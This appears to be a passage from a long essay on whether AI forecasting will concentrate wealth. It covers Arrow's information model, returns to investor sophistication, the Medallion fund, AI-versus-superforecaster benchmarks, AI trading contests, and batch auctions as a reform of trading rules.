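A forecast costs the same whether its owner invests a thousand dollars or a billion. *The Demand for Information and the Distribution of Income* (Arrow, 1986) used this fact to explain why richer people might earn higher returns. Suppose a forecast costs $100,000 a year and adds one percentage point to an investor's annual return. It earns $10 million a year for someone with $1 billion, but only $10,000 for someone with $1 million. The forecast is worth buying only for people with more than $10 million.

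The rich also buy better forecasts. In Arrow's model, an investor bets on an uncertain number at fixed odds, and can first pay to predict it more precisely. Let W be the investor's wealth, measured by how many units of precision it could buy, and H the number of units they do buy. Ignoring anything the investor knew beforehand, final wealth is proportional to

(W − H)√H

The first factor is the money left to bet, and the second is the benefit of precision. Their product is largest when W − H = 2H, so the investor spends a third of their wealth on information, and final wealth is proportional to W to the power 3/2. An investor with 300 units spends 100 on information and ends up with 200 × 10 = 2,000. One with 1,200 units spends 400 and ends up with 800 × 20 = 16,000. The second investor starts with four times as much as the first and ends up with eight times as much, which is twice the return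 per dollar.

Arrow thought this conclusion was too strong, because nobody believes that a person with 100 times as much money earns ten times the return. He suggested that wealthy people's time costs more and that information can remove only part of the uncertainty. The assumption of fixed odds matters even more for trading firms, because large bets in a real market move the price.

Even a modest difference in returns compounds over time. Over 20 years, money that earns 10% a year grows to 6.7 times its original value, and money that earns 5% grows to 2.7 times. If one person starts with $1 million at the higher rate and another with $100,000 at the lower one, the richer person goes from having 10 times as much money to 25 times as much.

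Arrow cited evidence that people with higher incomes earn higher returns, but he acknowledged other explanations. Some people may be rich because they invest well, and the rich may earn more because they take more risk. His model also allows for skilled investors, who produce information more cheaply, buy more of it and earn more. A firm with an unusually good AI system would have that kind of advantage.

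### When everyone's information improves

*Investor sophistication and capital income inequality* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, 2019) applies a similar idea to a whole market, where prices respond to what investors learn. All investors in the model can study companies, but sophisticated ones can process much more information.

The working-paper version, Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens (2015), compared this model with American data. A dollar invested in January 1989 in the shares held by investment companies and advisers, including mutual funds and hedge funds, grew to $5.32 by the end of 2012. A dollar invested in the shares held by everyone outside the large institutions, mostly individuals, grew to $3.28. From 1989 to 2000 the professionals earned 13.4% a year and the others 10.4%. The model produces a similar gap. About 80% of the model's gap comes from moving money into the right shares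 at the right time, and the rest comes from holding riskier ones.

Kacperczyk and his co-authors then compared their model with household surveys. Among households that invested in financial markets, the richest tenth received 61 times as much capital income (interest, dividends and realized gains) as the poorer half in 1989, and 129 times as much in 2013. In the simulation, the rich start with 38 times as much capacity to process information, the same as the ratio of the two groups' financial wealth in 1989. Both groups' capacity then grows at the same percentage rate, but inequality in capital income still grows by 134%, compared with 109% in the surveys.

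Wealth can become more concentrated even as the advantage in returns shrinks. The professionals' lead in annual returns narrowed from 3 percentage points before 2001 to 1.3 points afterwards, but their share of the stock market doubled from 23% to 46%. In the model, better-informed investors buy more shares and push up prices, and less-informed investors respond by moving into safer assets that pay less. The informed investors' lead on each dollar shrinks, but they invest many more dollars.

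The close fit does not prove that information caused the rise in inequality. Nobody can observe a household's capacity to process information, so the simulation assumes that this capacity matches wealth. Each survey covered different households. Saving out of high salaries could also have widened the gap. The professional group also includes mutual funds, so some of its gains went to ordinary savers.

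### One forecast, two investors

*Valuing Financial Data* (Farboodi, Singal and colleagues, 2025) uses American data from 1985 to 2019 to estimate how much two investors should be willing to pay each year for the same analysts' forecasts of earnings growth. One investor has $500,000, roughly the wealth of an average American household, and the other has $250 million, about the size of an average hedge fund.

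| | Investor with $500,000 | Investor with $250 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| If trades did not move prices | $3,130 (0.63% of wealth) | $1,063,000 (0.43%) |
| With realistic effects on prices | $2,030 (0.41% of wealth) | $129,000 (0.05%) |

If the forecasts cost $50,000 a year, only the large investor would buy them, as Arrow predicted. But that investor would gain just $129,000 a year before the cost and $79,000 after it, which adds 0.03% a year to their wealth, or about 0.6% over 20 years. The estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of $66,000 on the gain before the cost. Forecasts that anyone can buy therefore do little to concentrate wealth, though a much better forecast that nobody else has could do a good deal more.

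Price impact cuts the value of the forecasts by 88% for the large investor and 35% for the small one. It also matters more as forecasts improve. In the model, the number of shares an investor buys is

expected gain per share / (aV + λ)

where a is how much the investor dislikes risk, V is the remaining uncertainty about the share and λ is the price impact of each share bought. An investor with a poor forecast holds back mostly because of the uncertainty. As the forecast gets better, V shrinks and λ becomes the main limit. For a perfect forecaster, V is zero and λ is the only limit left.

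### How much a perfect forecaster could earn

In the earlier example of a $100 share that is really worth $112, a trader who is the only one to know this buys 6,000 shares at $106 and makes $36,000. More generally, if the price is wrong by D, the best single order earns

D²/4λ

The order costs $636,000. A trader with $1 billion can't profitably use the rest here, because an order for 12,000 shares would push the price to $112 and earn nothing. Traders call this limit the strategy's capacity. A patient trader could earn more by buying in tiny steps, each at a slightly higher price. If nobody noticed, the trader could make at most $72,000, by buying all 12,000 shares.

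Under the formula, a trader whose forecasts explain half of the variation in pricing errors earns half as much on average as a perfect forecaster. Even a flawless AI system could therefore at most double that trader's average profits in the same markets.

Covering more markets could raise profits much further. Earning $1 billion would take almost 28,000 opportunities worth $36,000 each. A team of analysts could not find that many in a year, but an AI system that follows every listed company might. Traders can also invest more money on longer-term forecasts, since they have more time to buy without moving the price.

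Even a perfect forecaster can't win more from a market than other traders are willing to lose, because those traders would eventually widen their spreads or stop trading.

### The Medallion fund

Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, is the best-known case of a lasting private advantage. Its computers search for price patterns that predict short-term movements. According to Econlib, some of the firm's statisticians said its bets paid off only 50% to 51% of the time after trading costs, so the profits depended on a very large number of trades.

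Medallion's returns averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. After fees, the average was about 39%, according to Faster Than Normal's *The Number That Shouldn't Exist*. The finance professor Bradford Cornell compared Medallion with an imaginary investor who always timed the stock market perfectly. LeCompte's summary of the result, *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, reports that this investor would have earned 39.8% a year, compared with Medallion's compound return of 63.3% before fees.

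Renaissance keeps Medallion from compounding by limiting it to about $10 billion and paying out the profits every year. The Wall Street Journal's *Renaissances $10 Billion Medallion Fund Gains 24% Year to Date* gives the same size. If $1 billion had compounded at 63.3% a year for 31 years, it would have grown to about $4 quadrillion, several times all the household wealth in the world. A $10 billion fund that earns 39% a year after fees and pays it all out gives its investors $78 billion over 20 years. If they could reinvest everything at the same rate, they would end up with about $7.2 trillion.

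The cap suggests that Medallion's methods stop working well with more money, since Renaissance could presumably raise far more than $10 billion and earn fees on it. The firm manages larger funds for outside investors, but they have done less well. In 2016, a slow year for Medallion, it made 25% after higher fees, while one of the outside funds returned 21.5% and another 10.7%, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). Taub (2025), in *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*, reported that the firm's equities fund for outside investors was up only 2.34% for the year, even after gaining 12.65% in November.

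Medallion's limited capacity kept it from taking over the market, but the fund still made a small group of people extremely rich. Faster Than Normal puts Renaissance's staff at about 300 and the fortune of its founder, James Simons, at $31.8 billion when he died in 2024. As of June 2026, ordinary investors could not buy into the fund, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026). A book review published by the CFA Institute describes employees' access to Medallion as "perhaps the greatest employment perk known to humankind" and asks what purpose the business serves. With so few staff and such high profits, Medallion looks more like an example of concentrated wealth than of waste.

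Medallion also shows that an advantage can survive competition, since rivals had three decades to copy it. But it is the most successful of thousands of funds, so it is a poor guide to what a typical firm with a better AI system would earn.

### Cheaper money for large companies

Better forecasting may also favour large companies outside finance. *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* (Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2018) argues that a large, old company produces more data for investors to study, which makes its shares less risky to own. The company can then raise money more cheaply and grow faster.

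In one simulation, a large company starts out five times the size of a small one, and investors' computing power grows by about 37% a year. The large company's cost of capital falls from around 50% of its earnings per share to about 1%. The small company benefits little until it has a longer record, then slowly catches up. If computing power stays at its 1985 level, the large company's growth slows steadily. The researchers chose some settings to give this mechanism a chance to matter, so the simulation shows only that the effect could be large.

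Evidence from share prices gives this view some support. *Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray and colleagues, 2020) found that the prices of large growth companies increasingly reflected future earnings, while those of small companies did not. An AI system that could judge a young company from very little data would narrow this gap.

### Cheap AI and new funds

Cheap AI could help small investors catch up. *Valuing Financial Data* estimates that, relative to wealth and after accounting for price impact, the forecasts were worth eight times as much to the small investor as to the large one. If an AI subscription gave both of them the same analysis for $240 a year, the small investor would gain more per dollar. That would help the small investor catch up only if the large one didn't have better analysis.

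New firms might benefit too. JP Morgan Asset Management wrote in late 2026 that AI-assisted coding and rented computing power had "lowered barriers for emerging talent". The fund managers interviewed for Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* disagreed. Amadeo Alentorn, who runs systematic equity funds at Jupiter Asset Management, said that AI lets people set up simple models, but that staying at the cutting edge takes huge investment because "it's simply an arms race". Jupiter pays for its systems out of a $30 billion business. It also has 20 years of live data that it collected itself, including records of its own trading costs, which nobody else can buy.

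Alentorn has an interest in saying that newcomers will struggle, and the article has no figures on how many new funds succeed. But one upcoming launch fits his account. Xantium, which is due to leave the hedge fund company Tudor in early 2027, will start with a record $9 billion and an established team, so its launch is little evidence of whether outsiders can get in.

Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, told Hedgeweek that AI agents are bad at coming up with trading ideas, partly because their training data contain few good examples. If so, the agents help experienced researchers most, since those researchers can supply the ideas. A better model could come up with good ideas itself, though an incumbent might get that model first.

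Small firms have sometimes overcome such disadvantages in other industries. In the model in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019), large firms generate more data and can afford more experiments, but small firms that use data well can still overtake them if they can first finance a period of losses. A trading firm would find that difficult if better-informed rivals kept winning its money.

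### Who is protected, and who gets paid

People who rarely trade lose little to better forecasters. An investor who buys an index fund, holds it for 30 years and then sells it makes only two trades. If forecasters' profits raised the cost of each trade from 0.05% to 0.1%, the investor would lose an extra 0.1% in total. The fund itself has to trade when companies join or leave the index, and forecasters can buy ahead of it, but the resulting loss is also small compared with a long-term return.

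Index funds are also a better response to well-informed rivals than giving up on stocks. Between 1989 and 2013, the less wealthy half of investing households in the surveys increased the share of their financial wealth in cash and similar assets from 33% to 46%. But only about a third of all surveyed households invested. Index funds can't help people without savings, and they don't stop forecasters from growing richer at the expense of active traders.

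The gains may also go to AI suppliers instead of traders. In the earlier example, a better forecasting system was worth $500,000 to each of two firms, whatever the other did. A sole supplier could charge each firm almost that much and collect nearly the whole $1 million prize. It could also use the system to trade. The wealth would still be concentrated, although perhaps less so if the supplier were a public company and many people's pension funds held its shares. If several suppliers offered similar systems, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them.

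So far, trading firms seem to be keeping most of the money, since Jane Street's computing contracts would take only about a tenth of its trading revenue. In 2025, that revenue was six times what a $10 billion fund would make at Medallion's average return before fees. So even if the size of one strategy is limited, a firm can earn far more by trading in many markets, though not all of Jane Street's revenue comes from forecasting.

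Large hedge funds also did well in 2025. Point72, which manages $41.4 billion, gained 17.5%, according to Bloomberg's *Point72 Up 17.5% in Double-Digit Year for Multistrat Funds* (2026). D.E. Shaw, which relies heavily on computer models, made 18.5% after fees in its largest fund and 28.2% in its second largest. Bhandari and Mackenzie (2026) also report, in *D.E. Shaw’s flagship funds trump market volatility to beat S&P 500*, that the two funds have averaged 12.9% and 14.4% a year since they opened in 2001 and 2004. Money growing at those rates for two decades produces the kind of gap in the earlier example, although pension funds and other outside clients can share in the gains.

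There is less sign that AI was responsible. Bridgewater, another large hedge fund company, has a fund of more than $5 billion that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. That fund gained 11% in 2025, while the firm's flagship fund gained 34% (Fortune, 2026). The flagship had averaged less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024, so one year's returns are weak evidence of which approach is better.

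## How accurate, profitable and exclusive AI forecasting is in late 2026

All four views depend on how much better an AI system can forecast than other traders and how long its owner can keep that lead. Trading firms rarely publish their forecasts, so most evidence on accuracy comes from public tournaments, where people and AI systems predict elections, wars, company results and economic data.

### How forecasts are scored

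A forecaster can be right to give an event an 80% chance even if it doesn't happen, so a fair test needs many forecasts. The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

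These scores mean little unless you know how hard the questions were. Someone who gives a 99% chance that the sun will rise tomorrow scores 0.0001. Someone who correctly gives 60–40 odds on each of a series of elections averages 0.24, even though nobody could do better. The blogger Scott Alexander concludes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that a score is informative only when compared with other forecasters' scores.

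The forecasting website Metaculus compares two teams directly. If p is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, and q is the probability that the humans gave to it, the bots' head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(p/q)

If the bots gave 45% and the humans 50%, the bots score about −10.5.

### A comparison with forecasts from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have predicted world events with unusual accuracy. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

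In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters' median forecast. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment than the data questions because many concern one-off events. In early results on the data questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

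The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard the questions were. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which experiments have found to be more accurate. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch invites AI companies to a contest in which both sides would answer the same questions at the same time with the same information. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but these are fair criticisms. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

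### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus asks professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots so that they can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), posted on 1 December, reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 93.5% of the time.

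Earlier seasons, which Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* also lists, were less close:

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast when professionals gave the outcome 50% | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% | Yes |
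| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | No |

The third column converts each average score into a yes-or-no forecast. The bots fell further behind in early 2025, then almost caught up by spring 2026. The small improvement between spring and summer could easily be due to chance.

The teams may not be equally good, despite the narrow gap. The spring comparison covered only 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been almost five points worse or more than two points better. The best individual humans still do slightly better than the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

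Bots may do better on the kinds of questions traders care about. According to Metaculus, in spring they lost to the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but beat them by 3.47 points on numerical questions. There were only about 20 numerical questions, so this is weak evidence. A bot from the startup Preseen has also won a Metaculus finance tournament. In July, Alexander judged that bots were very slightly better than the best humans in finance and very slightly worse in everything else.

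AI is weaker at some of the forecasts that would be most useful outside the market. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. A trader can profit just from predicting that demand for batteries will fall, but a battery company would also like to know how its sales would change if it cut its prices. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts there thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

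### What AI adds to the market price

A trader can't profit from a forecast that matches the market price. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent price for each market question, so an AI system can score well just by copying it. GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, estimated what such copying is worth. ForecastBench converts each adjusted Brier score B into an index, (1 − √B) × 100, on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets about 50. On the market questions in August 2026, the scores were:

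| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---:|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better by repeating the market price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. The test was slightly harsh because it compared entries with prices from the day the forecasts were due, ten days after the prices that entrants saw.

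Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to showing they could beat the market. With 527 entries, a couple would look this good by chance. But other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests, so luck is a less likely explanation.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market price and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, measures how much predictions improve when each forecast is combined with the price. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding forecasts from general AI models raised the probability given to the actual outcome by only about 0.1%, for example from 50% to 50.05%. Newer models did no better than older ones. In the one round with human data, adding superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, for example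 from 50% to almost 55%. Specialised systems that do their own research seemed to add somewhat more than general models, but the evidence for this was fragile.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a specialised system. On 1,610 questions from actively traded prediction markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using prices alone. The system's forecasts must therefore have contained information that prices did not reflect, and a trader could have profited from it if the mispricing exceeded trading costs.

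In a test by the Financial Times, an AI system predicted American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. Good Judgment notes that the system cited market prices as a main source in its explanations. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The cut happened, but forecasters who say 100% will sometimes be badly wrong, and we can't tell how often from one decision.

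### Whether forecasting has a ceiling

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of what happens depends on chance, and that skilled people can already predict most of the rest. If they are right, leading firms will end up with similar accuracy, and none will gain much from a better model. Otherwise, each new generation of AI could give its first users a new advantage.

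Daniel Reeves makes a similar case in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. In 2010 he and his co-authors compared prediction markets with simple statistical models for American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets' typical errors were only 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for films. Reeves thinks most events worth predicting are about as chaotic as next month's weather, and that AI will become only slightly better than the best humans.

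In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. Prediction markets on sport had Brier scores 0.04 better than always guessing 50%, while Metaculus professionals beat that baseline by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions. World events must therefore be more predictable than sport, although this doesn't show how far forecasts could improve on the professionals'. Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%.

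He also roughly estimated how much improvement is possible. Suppose skilled forecasters have set a market price of 50% for an event that will happen. If AI improves on them by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, the best possible AI would forecast 54% on average. He got 62% from an analogy with chess, in which computers kept improving long after they beat the world champion.

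Even the lower figure would be valuable to a trader. Suppose an AI system gives a probability of 64% to half of all such events and 36% to the other half, and these probabilities are correct. The events that happen will have been given an average probability of 54%, because about two-thirds of them come from the 64% group. For an event in that group, a trader can pay 50 cents for a contract worth 64 cents, an expected profit of 28% before costs. The profit would shrink as the trader's orders moved the price.

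### Fortunes on Kalshi and losses in trading contests

The most striking claims about profits come from forecasting startups. One founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events. FutureSearch, another startup, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rises or falls. Alexander believes these accounts, but both companies sell forecasts and so benefit from such claims.

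The Kalshi founder did not expect to repeat the result. He said his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were now competing for the rest. This is consistent with returns falling as more traders adopt AI. The sums were also small by the standards of finance. Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025 averaged $2 million every 27 minutes, including nights and weekends.

Such gains may come more from trading in many markets than from better judgment. Alexander points out that a person might need hours to find and value a mispriced contract, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this in hundreds of markets a week, so it could earn far more than an equally accurate human.

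General models have done badly when simply given money to trade. In Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, eight leading models each received $10,000 in each of four contests and traded American technology shares for two weeks. They made a profit in only 6 of the 32 cases and lost about a third of the money overall, according to a Bloomberg story that ThinkAdvisor carried in May 2026. The models traded too often, at bad times and in the wrong amounts. Given the same instructions, one model placed 158 trades and another placed 1,418.

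These results are weak evidence of what a trading firm could do with the same models. The contestants lacked proprietary research and good systems for placing orders, and stronger models have come out since. The typical model made money in only two of the 11 such contests tracked by Jim Moran's blog, but Moran told Bloomberg that the agents should perform better inside a top hedge fund.

AI has done better at narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, tested how well ten models could predict whether company earnings would be above or below estimates. The best result was ChatGPT's in the last quarter of 2025, when it was right 68% of the time. But traders can't profit from a correct prediction if the share price already reflects it.

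Forecasts of mergers are easier to compare with the market. Suppose a buyer has offered $50 a share for a company whose shares would fall to $30 if the deal collapsed. A share price of $46 implies about an 80% chance of completion. A trader whose AI system correctly estimates the chance at 90% can buy at $46 and expect to make $2 a share.

The hedge fund Balyasny uses AI for this kind of trade. OpenAI, which supplies it with models, describes agents that update the probability of a deal as new filings arrive. Robinson (2026), in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*, refers to earlier reporting that Balyasny's AI beat the market's odds on mergers. Market odds are the right benchmark for a trader, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many deals the test covered and whether they were still undecided when the AI made its forecasts.

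### Luck, selection and hindsight

Some traders will make money even if none has any skill. All 11 contests that Moran tracked had at least one profitable model, but this is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. At Alpha Arena's 19% success rate, a contest between eight independent models would have at least one profitable model 81% of the time.

The Kalshi result is harder to explain by luck. If every bet had fair odds, no strategy could have more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. But if 100,000 people tried, one or two might succeed, and the others would have little reason to tell a blogger they had failed. Rankings in forecasting tournaments are also unstable. Preseen finished third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, but its Chestnut bot was 40th partway through the summer one.

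The public record could exaggerate what startups have achieved and also miss the best private systems. A startup that sells forecasts wants publicity for its gains, whereas a trading firm with a profitable system would rather not alert its rivals. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that when AI trading strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while".

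Tests on past events have a different problem, because the outcomes may be in a model's training data. A model trained in 2026 has data on the March 2020 crash in share prices, for example, and telling it to ignore that data doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus and others, cites a study in which the Brier scores of models told to ignore the outcome differed by 52% from those of models that hadn't been trained on it. Web searches can also return pages written after the event. The AIA Forecaster's developers found such leaks in 1.65% of its search results in a test on past questions.

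Forecasts of events that haven't happened yet avoid this problem, but it takes a long time to collect enough of them. In the earlier example, it took thousands of bets to tell a model that was right 52% of the time from one that was right 51% of the time, so a two-week trading contest is far too short.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Much of a specialised forecaster's advantage comes from its scaffolding, the software that controls what a general model searches for and how it combines its answers. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolding beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points a question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolding is equivalent to about nine months of progress.

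By November 2026, Alexander estimated the lag at about six months and expected general models to match the best human forecasters by the end of the year. At 0.9 points a month, a six-month lead amounts to about five points. If a rival gave the actual outcome a 50% probability, the leader would typically give it about 53%.

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Adding the two lags suggests that anyone could download a model that forecasts as well as today's best specialised systems in about nine months. This estimate is rough because Raschka used general benchmarks instead of forecasting tests.

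The lag could be shorter, since people can add scaffolding to open models too. Seven of the ten best bot makers in the spring tournament were hobbyists, according to Metaculus. Some of the ten best bots in the autumn 2025 tournament took less than 40 hours to build. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) claims that the startup's small model forecasts about as well as superforecasters and runs on a single GPU.

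The lag could also be longer if a company uses its best model privately before releasing it. But among systems that people can buy or download, exclusive access to the best forecasts seems to last months rather than years.

### What rivals cannot download

A firm can keep its data private even after rivals have caught up with its models. Bridgewater's AI system draws on more than 100 million documents from 135 outside sources, along with the firm's own research and discussions, according to Robinson. A competitor could probably buy many of the outside documents, but not the internal ones. Coatue has decades of notes on its investment decisions and how they turned out, which could help an AI system learn from the firm's mistakes.

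AI Street's *Bridgewater CEO* reports that Bridgewater's chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, described the returns of the firm's AI fund as "uncorrelated to what our humans do". If so, the AI is finding opportunities that Bridgewater's staff would miss, though rivals' AI systems might find them too.

Large firms can make more forecasts than small ones because they can afford more computing power. FutureSearch charged Alexander $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. A hobbyist can afford that for an important question, but 10,000 such forecasts a day would cost $20 million over 250 trading days. The leading bots in the autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 a question, which would reduce the total to $3.5 million. Jane Street could pay either amount out of its computing budget, but most small firms could not.

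Capital matters more in share and bond markets than on prediction markets, where a few thousand dollars can be enough to correct a price. Arrow's argument about wealthy investors applies to firms in those larger markets. If two firms have the same forecast, the one with more money to invest earns more from it, even when both use the same AI model.

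## Changes to trading rules: batch auctions, delays and taxes

Exchanges could end much of the race for speed by changing how they match orders. Some of these changes would also affect forecasting firms, but how much depends on how long a firm's lead lasts and how many rivals have the same forecast.

### Many orders, one price

The best-known proposal is to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. Budish, Cramton and Shim suggest holding one every tenth of a second, for example. Traders can send, change or cancel orders during each interval, but they can't see each other's new orders. When it ends, the exchange finds the price at which the most shares can change hands.

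Suppose three buyers and three sellers send orders during one interval:

- Ann will buy 300 shares at up to $100.04, Bob 200 at up to $100.02, and Cara 400 at up to $99.99.
- Dan will sell 200 shares at $99.98 or more, Eve 300 at $100.02 or more, and Finn 500 at $100.05 or more.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $99.98 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
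| $100.00 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| $100.02 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| $100.04 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| $100.05 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The auction clears at $100.02. Ann and Bob buy 500 shares from Dan and Eve at that price, even though Ann would have paid more and Dan would have accepted less. Cara and Finn can wait for the next auction. It makes no difference who sent an order first.

When buy and sell orders don't match exactly, the exchange needs a rule for dividing the shares among traders. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) points out that dividing them in proportion to order size would encourage traders to order more than they want.

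In the earlier example of sniping, the market maker had five equally fast rivals, so it was able to cancel its offer of 1,000 shares at $100.01 only one time in six. In a batch auction, the cancellation takes effect if it arrives before the interval ends, so the market maker almost always cancels in time.

Batch auctions also protect a market maker who is too slow to cancel. Arriving first no longer helps the five rivals, so they have to outbid one another for the 1,000 shares. A bid of $100.05 loses to one of $100.06, and the bidding continues until the price reaches the shares' new value of $100.10, where there is no profit left. The market maker sells the shares for what they are worth, so it doesn't need a wider spread to cover losses to snipers.

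### A lead of 0.1 milliseconds and a lead of two hours

A batch auction cancels a trader's lead only if slower traders can get their orders into the same batch. Suppose each batch lasts for a time L, and a fast trader can act on news d sooner than a slower one. If the fast trader's order is equally likely to arrive at any point in the batch, the slower trader misses the auction only when that order arrives in the last d of it. The chance that both land in the same batch is therefore

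(L − d)/L

as long as d is shorter than L. Otherwise it is zero.

| Lead | Batch of 100 milliseconds | Batch of 5 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 milliseconds | 99.9% | 99.998% |
| 2 seconds | 0% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 0% | 0% |

With 100-millisecond batches, a lead of 0.1 milliseconds matters only one time in a thousand. In the earlier example, sniping was worth $9,000 a day and fast equipment cost $1,500. A firm 0.1 milliseconds faster than everyone else could now make at most about $9 a day from its lead, so it would not buy the equipment.

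A forecaster with a two-hour lead can trade in 72,000 of these auctions before anyone else catches up. To cancel that lead 99.9% of the time, each batch would have to last 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, which is longer than investors who needed cash could wait.

An AI model that reads a company's report two seconds sooner than its rivals falls between these cases. Batches of 100 milliseconds would not affect its lead, but five-second batches would cancel it 60% of the time.

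Batch auctions can also affect forecasting when several firms reach the same conclusion at about the same time. Suppose someone offers 1,000 shares at $100, and two firms know that the shares are worth $112. In continuous trading, the first firm to arrive makes $12,000. In a batch auction, the firms bid each other up to $112, and the seller gets the extra $12,000. If only one firm knows, it can bid $100 and keep the $12,000.

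Competition is usually less fierce than this, because firms can also choose how much to buy. In the earlier market, where each 1,000 shares moves the price by $1, informed traders' total profit falls from $36,000 with one trader to $20,000 with five and $11,000 with eleven.

Batch auctions could stop firms that rent the same AI model from racing to use its forecasts first. They would also make a copy of a rival's system less valuable, which might prevent some wasteful spending. But they would not reduce the profit of a firm with exclusive access to a model.

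### How forecasters can make batches expensive

Batch auctions may also cost investors more than continuous trading if many traders are well informed. In *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) show that market makers can then charge more than they need to break even, no matter how many of them compete.

In a dollar version of their simplest example, a share seems to be worth $100, but any buyer may know something good about it. One order to buy therefore suggests a value of $101, and two suggest $102. Either one or two orders will arrive, with equal probability, and the auction price is the highest offer to sell that the auction must accept to fill them.

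A market maker who offers one share at $101 and another at $102 breaks even, but would do better by asking $101.50 for the first share. If one order arrives, the market maker makes an extra 50 cents, and if two arrive, both shares still sell for $102.

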